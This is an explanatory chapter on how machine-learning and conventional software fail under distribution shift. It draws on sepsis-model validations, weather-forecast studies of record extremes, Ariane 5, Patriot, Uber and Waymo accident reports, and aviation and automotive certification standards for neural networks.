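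Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured its AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUROC of 0.63 in the researchers' test, compared with Epic's own figures of 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert for nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis.

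The two results measure different things. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but the definitions differed. Part of the drop from 0.83 to 0.63 is therefore concept shift, because the definition of sepsis changed, but the study does not separate this from the effect of the new hospital.

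The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the model gave results from 0.47 to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

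Epic's second version did much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. The old version had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results roughly matched the developer's.

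Each health system had first tuned the new version on its own past records. This probably helped, but the comparison cannot show how much, because the new version also uses a different kind of model. The health systems still needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, at 37. Even with those settings, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct.

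The first version is a logistic regression and the second adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so neither is a neural network. One of the best-known field failures in machine learning therefore involved a formula with fixed coefficients that would fit on a few pages.

### Formulas and hand-set thresholds

Handwritten rules can fail for the same reasons. For example, an alarm might sound whenever a patient's temperature reaches 38 °C. Elderly patients with sepsis often have no fever, so the alarm would miss more cases on the new ward even though its code had not changed.

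The performance of simple clinical scores also varies between sites. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a model for general practice that scored 0.80 or 0.84 at one Dutch hospital, depending on the version, but 0.70 in the corresponding test at another hospital. The hospitals had again used different definitions of sepsis.

A doctor who reads the fever rule can predict, before the ward opens and without collecting any data, that it will fail on patients who don't run a fever. This is one advantage over the tissue network, because nobody can predict from the network's weights at which hospital it will perform poorly.

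### Weather that breaks records

Weather forecasting lets researchers compare learned and hand-built models on the same change in the data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared neural networks, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European weather centre's conventional program, which solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. For each place and calendar month, they looked for temperatures and wind speeds in 2020 that broke the records from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, as well as many records for cold and wind.

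Most of the networks beat HRES on average, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking events at almost every lead time (how many hours or days ahead the forecast is made). The networks forecast too few heat records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation.

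Even a perfect network of this kind would show part of this pattern. Suppose Saturday is equally likely to reach 36 °C or 42 °C, and the record is 40 °C. Training on squared error teaches the network to forecast the average, 39 °C, because its expected squared error is 9, against 18 for a forecast of either 36 °C or 42 °C. The network never forecasts a record, and it is three degrees too low on every Saturday that sets one. HRES calculates a single possible future, so it would forecast 42 °C about half the time. Evaluating only record days favours HRES and leaves out its false alarms.

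*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same statistical correction to every model's forecasts before comparing them. After this correction, GraphCast and FuXi provide the most information about extremes in most settings.

Newer networks avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared such networks with the European centre's physics ensemble for 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A routine statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's figure to 9% to 16%, but the networks still gave more accurate probabilities for records.

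Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also found that four AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records. The results for wind were mixed. One network did worse throughout, and two others lost their lead on the most extreme winds ten days ahead. For heat records two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage came from occasions when no record fell, because it gave fewer false alarms. When a record fell, its forecasts were 3.1% worse than those of the physics ensemble. Some rankings changed when the researchers checked the forecasts against a different reconstruction of the actual weather.

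The gap that Zhang and colleagues measured has therefore closed for temperature, at least by the overall scores, but not clearly for wind. Heat records are also an easier test than they seem, because a temperature that is new to one town may resemble conditions from elsewhere in a network's global training data, as Van Velthoven and colleagues note.

*HydroTuring* (2026) tests a published flood-forecasting network on invented storms up to ten times as large as the largest in its test series. The network predicted that only 35 of 526 millimetres of added rain would run off into the river, although most of it should, because real ground can absorb only so much water. The test used substitute inputs for an average river basin and did not cover the full operational system. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers withheld the years with the highest flows, and even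 models that combined learning with physical equations also underestimated the largest floods.

### Why a network gives no warning

The flood network returned a number for the giant storm, as it would for a drizzle. A network multiplies and adds whatever it receives. Ordinary training gives it no separate output for flagging inputs unlike anything in the training data, because the loss depends only on its answers to the training examples.

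A classifier's confidence is a poor substitute for field measurements. A classifier whose only classes are cat and dog divides its softmax output between them even for a photograph of a bicycle. Confidence can also rise as inputs move further from the training data. Suppose a classifier is trained on inputs x between −1 and 1, and its raw scores for two classes are 2x and −2x. At x = 1, softmax gives the first class 0.982. At x = 10, softmax gives it more than 0.999999999999999. Networks of max(0, z) units tend to behave this way because their scores eventually change linearly as the input moves further out, and the gap between the highest score and the others usually grows.

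Conventional code gives no warning by default either. The altitude program would calculate a gap even for an altitude of minus five million feet. A programmer can prevent this by adding a line that rejects impossible altitudes. The same kind of range check works on a network's inputs, and would reject a heart rate of 700 before it reached the sepsis model. But a range check can't recognise an unfamiliar image, because each pixel still has an ordinary value between 0 and 255.

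### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to fill this gap by scoring each input for familiarity. One simple method, MaxLogit, uses the classifier's largest raw output as the score. Others use CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, to compare each input image with the names of the familiar classes.

*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) tests detectors of unfamiliar images, using ImageNet as the familiar data and four other image collections as the unfamiliar data. The best CLIP-based detector had an average AUROC of 92.6%, meaning it ranked a familiar image above an unfamiliar one about 93% of the time. The best detector that didn't use language scored 87.8%.

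Those figures make the detectors sound better than they would be in use. *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) defines a second measure as the percentage of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The CLIP-based detector accepted 32.9% of unfamiliar images, and the best detector without language accepted 52.6%.

If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the CLIP-based detector checks 100,000 images, it will flag about 67 of the 100 unfamiliar images, but also 4,995 familiar ones. Only about 1.3% of the images it flags will be unfamiliar.

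These tests also oversimplify the task. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) notes that researchers usually decide in advance which data count as familiar. An engineer cares more about whether the network's answer is wrong, and a network may classify an unusual image correctly or a familiar-looking one incorrectly.

Other methods estimate a network's overall accuracy on new data without the right answers, for example from its confidence or from how often several networks agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that current methods fail when the groups in the data have strong misleading correlations. The skin-cancer network that relied on doctors' ink marks shows the difficulty, because it could be very confident in a wrong diagnosis of a harmless spot with a mark beside it.

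A model's confidence estimates can remain reliable under some shifts in the data. In the study by Wessel and colleagues, heat records occurred about 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied, close to the ideal ratio of 1. Forecasters can check this figure every day because they soon learn the actual temperature. A hospital checking predictions of sepsis has to wait for a diagnosis and agree on what counts as sepsis.

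## Accident reports: components outside the conditions they were built for

Field measurements show how far accuracy falls when conditions change, but they rarely explain an individual failure. Accident investigators have to find out which assumption failed and whether a repair would have prevented the accident. They have done this for conventional code and, more recently, for automated cars that probably rely on neural networks.

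### Ariane 5: a number too large for 16 bits

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up a little over 30 seconds after lift-off. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the loss to conventional code that had worked well on the older Ariane 4.

The code ran in a unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. It converted the horizontal bias, a 64-bit number that depends on the rocket's horizontal speed, into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias could not get that high during the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained horizontal speed five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias passed the limit and the conversion failed. The unit then shut down its processor, as its specification required for any such error.

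A backup unit running in parallel had the same software and had shut down about 0.05 seconds earlier for the same reason. The failed main unit sent out diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart. Shutting down makes sense if a random hardware fault has damaged one unit and the other is healthy. Here the hardware of both units was healthy, and a second copy of the same program gave no more protection than a second copy of the same neural network would.

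The calculation that failed aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose in flight. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of an Ariane 4 requirement, which allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment. Ariane crews had used that feature once, in 1989. The function would have ended on schedule if the horizontal bias had stayed below the limit for about ten more seconds.

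The engineers had found seven variables that might be too large to convert and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's requirements, and nobody tested the unit against it. According to Lions, a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

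The board completed its inquiry in five weeks. Its investigators read the memory of both recovered units and found that the code was consistent with the failure. Simulations using the real flight path reproduced the chain of events. The board recommended switching off the alignment function after lift-off, adding the flight path to the specifications and tests, and checking the flight software for implicit assumptions about the values it receives.

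### Patriot: a clock that drifted

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not engage an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributes the failure to how the battery's computer converted time, a fault that produced no error message.

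The computer counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To predict where a target would appear next, it converted the count into seconds, with only 24 bits for the result. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. GAO's figures correspond to a loss of about 95 billionths of a second for every tenth of a second on the clock. As the clock ran, the radar searched farther and farther from the missile's true position.

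| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the target would fall outside the search area, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. The Patriot's designers had expected it to operate in Europe for a few hours at a time, against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 mph. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in place for long periods and faced missiles flying at about 3,750 mph. The shift in the search area grows with both running time and target speed, so both changes made it worse.

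On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The Patriot could not track a target once the shift reached 50%. Because the shift is proportional to time, it would reach 50% after 20 hours, but Army officials did not calculate this before the attack. They assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

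American Patriots had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders had decided against portable ones for fear they might shut the system down. GAO could still confirm the Army's explanation by studying the programs, including the machine instructions that caused the clock error, because that error depends only on the code and how long the system has been running. GAO also checked the correction by redoing the key calculations.

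The faults in Ariane 5 and the Patriot were deterministic. Any Ariane 5 with the same software and flight path would have lost both inertial reference units, and any Patriot with the same software would have had the same clock error after 100 hours of continuous operation.

### Tempe: changing labels and a rule about history

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The car's software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted its path.

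| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | not moving, partly in the car's way |
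| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Its changing labels did so much harm because a separate rule made the program stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's label changed.

Suppose a person is 8 metres to the left of the car's lane, then 6.6 metres a second later and 5.2 metres a second after that. The three positions show that the person is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the lane in under four seconds, whether the label is "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". But if the label changes at the third position and the program ignores the first two, it has only one position and can't calculate a speed. In that situation, the Tempe software treated the object as stationary or predicted that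 it would move as objects with that label typically do. For a bicycle in a traffic lane, that could mean riding along the lane.

Additional rules in the program made the outcome worse. The program assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and ignored them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

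When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the program would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

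The car had hand-set limits on braking force and on how quickly that force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had begun braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the same calculation gives an impact speed of a little over 20 mph.

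The software was only part of the cause. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show on her phone. According to the NTSB, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

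### How much of the Tempe failure was learned?

The rules about tracking history, goals and delayed braking are conventional logic, as NTSB describes them. The unstable labels came from the perception software, which in a car of that period probably included neural networks. But NTSB does not identify which parts were trained or explain what in the sensor data changed the label from "vehicle" to "other", so the record doesn't show whether a learned component produced the wrong labels.

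NTSB attributes the missing pedestrian label to the woman crossing away from a crosswalk, but this explains the missing goal better than the missing label. Elsewhere NTSB says the software could predict a mid-block crossing if it continually classified someone as a pedestrian. The software must therefore have been able to use that label away from crosswalks, and it is unclear why it did not do so here.

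Uber's changes to the rules are easier to follow than its changes to perception. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the rule changes: the program now keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, no longer delays braking, and brakes hard even if this can only make a collision less severe. Volvo's emergency braking also stays on. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. Uber reported that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking with more than four seconds left.

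The new software contained other changes, so the simulation cannot show how much each repair contributed. The stable label suggests that Uber had improved perception, but the NTSB does not describe how. Keeping the earlier positions might have been enough by itself, since they would have shown an object moving towards the car's lane.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after media reports that one of Waymo's cars had driven around a stopped school bus (*ODI Resume*, 2025). Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles that December.

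NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the defect. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing. The failure closely resembles Ariane 5's, because a feature that had caused no such trouble before began to fail when its inputs changed.

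Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such incidents, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. After the update, the cars were supposed to prioritise staying still for a school bus over getting out of its way. Retraining a network could produce this change, though it sounds more like a handwritten rule. The prediction method may well be a neural network, but Waymo does not specify this and left the field for the cause of the defect blank, so readers of the filing cannot tell whether a learned part was at fault.

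The update did not end the incidents. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from a regulator, mentions 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented by late November 2025. A year later, NHTSA began examining whether the repair had been adequate, since most of the incidents had happened after November 2025, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026). Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

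At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. NTSB's account is preliminary and does not yet give a probable cause, but it shows that repeated incidents do not by themselves prove that the original software fault remained.

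Two other recalls leave a similar gap. In April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water but slowed down instead of stopping. It seems to have recognized the hazard, and the fault was in how it responded. Waymo's first repair was to keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This narrowed the operational design domain but left the driving software unchanged while Waymo worked on a permanent fix.

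The other recall followed incidents in which Waymo cars entered closed motorway lanes, including seven cars in the San Francisco area on 18 May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes such incidents to the cars giving other hazards too much priority "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first explanation concerns decision-making and the second perception, and Waymo's updates changed both. The cause field is blank in the filings for both recalls.

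### Distribution shift without training data

Ariane 5's horizontal speed and the Patriot's 100 hours of running were both distribution shifts, even though neither component had any training data. Failing when conditions change therefore does not distinguish networks from conventional code, although networks may fail this way more often or less predictably.

The Tempe crash also shows that stated operating conditions can leave out an assumption the software depends on. The car met Uber's written conditions. It was on a mapped route, on a dry road and within the 45 mph limit, and Uber allowed testing at night. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. But the rules for predicting paths relied on an assumption about where people cross the road, and the pedestrian crossed elsewhere.

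### Finding the assumption in code or in weights

Conventional code and neural network components may still differ in a narrower way. In the Ariane and Patriot cases, investigators could identify the instructions that failed and work out which other inputs would cause the same failure. Ariane's code would fail on any horizontal bias too large for 16 bits, and Patriot's on any run long enough to push the target out of the search area. NTSB could do much the same for Uber's rules. For example, any object whose label kept changing would repeatedly lose its history. But for the labels themselves, NTSB could only list what the software returned and when.

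If a network produced those labels, investigators could not expect to find one weight that stood for "people cross at crosswalks", but they could still learn a great deal by experiment. They could replay the recorded sensor data through the frozen network, then remove the bicycle, brighten the scene or move the woman to a crosswalk, and see which change produced the label "pedestrian". They could also check how many training examples showed people pushing bicycles at night.

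Such experiments can identify a cause well enough to guide a repair, but they don't show investigators every other input that would fail. For Ariane 5, investigators could determine all the failing inputs from the size limit. The experiments also require a recording or a good reconstruction of the inputs, whereas investigators could calculate the Patriot's clock error without either.

The Ariane code did not fully explain the failure either. A reader could see that three conversions had no protection, but Lions found no explanation for this in the code. Investigators had to learn from the project's history that the engineers, reasoning about Ariane 4, had expected horizontal bias to stay small. The large volume of project documents had hidden this reasoning from outside reviewers. The board therefore recommended giving the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code itself.

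The effects of retraining a network are also harder to predict than those of repairing conventional code. Engineers could remove the Ariane fault by switching off a function that was useless in flight, and they could predict the effect from the code. Conventional repairs can have side effects too, especially in large systems where one part's output is another part's input. Waymo's school-bus fault began with a change to prediction, although an older feature made the cars drive on.

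These cases are only weak evidence for the narrower difference. None of the investigators published an attempt to explain a network's error from its weights, so the cases don't show that such an attempt would fail. Also, Lions's board and GAO examined the code, whereas the Waymo filings are a manufacturer's own descriptions on a form that evidently can be submitted without stating a cause. Outsiders couldn't use a similar form to find a faulty line in ordinary code either.

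The selection of accidents is also uneven. The Ariane 5 and Patriot failures are famous partly because their explanations are so clear. In each, a single number did not fit the space provided. Many failures of conventional code involve timing, or interactions between millions of lines, and can take far longer to explain. A handful of accidents also can't be used to estimate failure rates, because the reports don't count how often similar components worked in new conditions. A fairer test would need an accident in which investigators had the frozen network, its training data and a full recording of its inputs, and tried to explain the error as precisely as Lions's board explained the loss of Ariane 5.

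## Engineering standards and the record of design intent

The Ariane 5 investigators had to search the project's files to learn why three conversions had no protection, because the code didn't include the reason. Software safety standards are meant to prevent this by making developers record, as they write a program, which requirement each part serves. A team that trains a network can also keep very detailed records of the training, but these don't show which requirement each part of the network serves.

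### What DO-178C asks of code

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets five levels of rigour according to the harm a failure could do. A failure of level A software could destroy the aircraft. A level C failure would noticeably cut safety margins or add to the crew's workload, and a level E failure would not affect safety.

For levels A to C, developers have to link the aircraft's system requirements to the software's high-level requirements, the high-level requirements to the low-level ones, and the low-level ones to the source code. They also link requirements to tests. At level D, the links don't have to reach the source code.

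Engineers follow the links down from the requirements to find any that haven't been implemented or tested, and up from the code to find code that has no corresponding requirement. Developers remove that code if it does nothing useful; otherwise, they write the missing requirement and send it to the safety analysts, who may never have considered it. Reviewers also compare the code with the low-level requirements. For the most critical software, the reviewer has to be someone other than the programmer.

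### One requirement, followed to its lines

The altitude warning is small enough to trace completely. Its high-level requirement is to warn the crew when the aircraft is more than 300 feet from the selected altitude.

| Low-level requirement | Code | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is the size of the difference between the two altitudes | Line 41: gap = abs(x1 − x2) | (10,000, 10,200) and (10,200, 10,000) both give 200 |
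| Warn if the gap exceeds 300 feet | Line 42: if gap > 300 then warn | 300 gives no warning, 301 gives one |

If the aircraft maker lowers the limit to 250 feet, an engineer can follow the links to line 42 and its two tests, and line 41 stays as it is.

Suppose a reviewer finds that line 43 turns the warning off above 45,000 feet. A programmer may have known that the altimeter is unreliable at that height, or the line may be left over from another aircraft. Tests written from the requirements might never use such an altitude, so they could all pass. But line 43 has no link to any requirement, so somebody has to explain it or delete it.

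### One weight, followed backwards

A single weight in a middle layer of the airport sign detector might have the value 0.0137. If engineers saved the data, the seed and the software, they could rerun the training and list every small step that changed the weight, along with the images used in each step. Few programmers leave such a complete history of their code. But every step had the same purpose, which was to lower the loss on the images used in that step.

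Naming the requirement that the weight serves is much harder. Training on images of fog changed it, and so did training on images from Boston and images taken at dusk. An accurate trace table would link the weight to the requirements for fog, Boston and dusk, and would do the same for nearly every other weight. If the fog requirement then changed, the links would point to the whole network, so the table would not help engineers find which weights to change.

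Working upwards from the weight doesn't help much either. An engineer can set it to zero and rerun the tests. If no answer changes, the weight may be like useless code, it may matter only in some scene that the tests leave out, or another weight may have nearly the same effect. The reviewer could tell which altitudes line 43 affects by reading it.

Weights are not a problem merely because they are numbers. In the three-line altitude network, the 1s and −1s have a clear purpose, which is to subtract one altitude from the other. Conventional code also contains numbers that nobody derived from a requirement. An autopilot may have a gain, which sets how hard it corrects a given altitude gap. Engineers found the value by trial and error, much like a weight, and kept it because the aircraft flew well. But the gain has a known purpose, and the engineers know roughly what will happen if they raise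 it.

### The pedestrian nobody can specify

ISO 26262, the main software safety standard for cars, rates risks from A to D, with D the highest. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined how well its first edition suited machine learning. Like earlier critics, they found that the standard assumes developers can specify a component's behaviour completely and check each stage of the design against the one before. A training set can't replace that specification, because it covers only some of the inputs.

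Salay and colleagues give the example of a component that recognises pedestrians. Its top-level requirement, to identify pedestrians, is clear enough for engineers to link it to the danger of hitting one. Engineers can also write careful requirements for the training images. But nobody has the rule that should sit between these two levels and separate pedestrians from everything else. Salay and colleagues cite evidence from psychology that people learn such categories partly from examples and that rules capture them only in part.

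A partial rule can still help. For example, software can reject any detected pedestrian taller than 9 feet, but this check won't catch a mailbox misidentified as a pedestrian.

Salay and colleagues then reviewed the 34 techniques that the standard lists for individual software units. They judged that about 40% do not apply to machine learning at all. One is the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, which has no counterpart in a network. Testing at boundary values works unchanged because it doesn't require looking inside the component. Walk-throughs, in which colleagues read the code together, would need adapting.

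The 40% figure is less serious than it sounds, because many of the techniques assume a language such as C. Salay and colleagues note that this also makes it hard to get approval for functional or logic programming, even though both are mature ways of writing conventional code. They suggest that the standard should state the purpose of each technique, such as making the software clearer, and let developers achieve it in other ways.

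A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), is more informative because it separates the lack of a specification from the difficulty of reading a network. It covers all 83 software methods in the standard. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the verification methods, such as inspection and formal analysis, would remain usable, and did the same for the testing methods. They counted a "highly recommended" method twice as much as a "recommended" one and averaged the results over the four risk levels.

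| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

Without a specification, engineers lose about half of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods. If they have a specification but can't read the implementation, they lose three quarters of the verification methods and almost none of the testing methods. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks fit this second case, with the score table as their specification.

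A pedestrian detector has neither a full specification nor a readable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki did not score this combination, but any method that works when both are missing must also work when only one is, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can still work.

These percentages depend on the researchers' judgement of each method. They also don't measure safety, because they count every method equally, and one good test campaign may find more faults than several naming rules. The analysis is also dated, since the International Organization for Standardization published a separate document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024.

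### The aviation committee's list of gaps

The joint AI committee of aviation's standards bodies reached similar conclusions in its April 2021 statement of concerns, which SAE International published in the United States as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The statement compares existing standards for software, hardware and whole systems with the way developers build machine learning systems.

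In their 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE sum up the mismatch as three gaps:

- Conventional engineering starts from knowledge, written down as requirements and models, while machine learning starts from data.
- People design conventional software for other people to read and audit, but they can't directly understand the design of a complex trained model.
- Engineers can trace source code to functional requirements, but they can't directly trace the detailed design that a training program produces.

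Randomness does not cause these gaps. Even if a network's output were identical, bit for bit, on every run and every computer, its behaviour would still come from data, its design would still be unreadable, and its weights would still have no links to requirements. A conventional simulation that uses random draws avoids these problems because its developers can write down its requirements, read its code and trace every line to a requirement.

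However, Bezzecchi and colleagues find that the statement is also concerned with "probabilistic design techniques" and the uncertainty that probabilistic performance measures bring into a conventional system. For a frozen model, though, those are probabilities over inputs.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that developers may find it hard to describe a trained model's behaviour fully through the step-by-step refinement of requirements they use for conventional systems. It added that nobody can separate the model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. EASA's account of the problem doesn't mention chance either.

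### A standard still in draft

In response, the committee is drafting a new standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. As of 5 December 2026, EUROCAE's target date is 31 December, and the committee is due to meet on 7 December. In August 2025, the target was June 2026, SAE's first ballot had already produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE was inviting more through its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE expects supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, in June 2027.

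According to the 2025 slides, the first edition will cover only supervised learning, in which every training example has a label, and only models that do not change in use. It also goes no higher than level C, so it can't support the approval of a network whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

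They also describe a disagreement about what kind of evidence should count. The draft concentrates on the development process, as DO-178C does. The FAA is concerned that this takes attention away from the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of that model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and to show that the deployed system meets them. This concern is reasonable, because a record of careful development is most convincing when a reader can check the product against it, and with a network the reader can check only the behaviour.

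The FAA has agreed to one way of approving a network, for a Collins Aerospace function that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins had to supply details of the training data, the training process and the test results. This was an easy case because the function is level D, where DO-178C doesn't require links down to the code, and because the small network replaces a slower conventional algorithm. Engineers could presumably use that algorithm to get correct answers, as they used the score table in collision avoidance.

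### What regulators accept in place of line-by-line tracing

EASA published the second issue of its own guidance, a concept paper, in March 2024. The guidance too initially excludes levels A and B, and it excludes systems that keep learning in use. It describes a W-shaped process, which *CoDANN II*, by EASA and Daedalean (2021), presents as an adaptation of the V-shaped process used for conventional systems. In the V, engineers work down from requirements to an implementation and back up through tests. The W adds steps for managing data, training a model and verifying what it learned.

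The fog requirement of the sign classifier shows how this would work in practice:

1. Engineers define what fog means for the network, for example as a range of image contrast, and link this to the fog in which the whole system must operate.
2. They set requirements for the fog images, such as how accurate the labels must be. They link each data set to its original source and make sure that every processing step can be repeated.
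3. They divide the operating conditions into boxes and count the images in each, to find combinations with too few.
4. They train the network and record the settings. They also examine how much the result depends on details such as the starting weights or a few wrong labels.
5. They test the network on separate fog images, including difficult ones, and confirm that every requirement has a test.

The fog requirement is now linked to images used in training and to test results obtained afterward, but not to particular weights.

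The code that runs a neural network is easier to trace to requirements than the network itself. EASA expects the ordinary rules for aviation software to apply to this code, so a reviewer can trace the line that multiplies two numbers to a requirement for multiplying them. This tracing doesn't show whether the network works well, because the same fully traced code could run a good sign detector or a useless one.

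DO-178C's links also expose behaviour that nobody asked for, such as line 43. In place of this check, EASA asks engineers to evaluate the model's performance over all pairs of operating conditions. For example, the classifier's three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day form 40 pairs, such as fog with dusk or fog with Boston, and 16 well-chosen scenes can cover them all. Those scenes would leave 32 of the 48 full combinations untested, possibly including fog at dusk in Boston. Engineers can easily test all 48, but twenty conditions of four values each would give about a trillion combinations, and pairs might be all they could manage.

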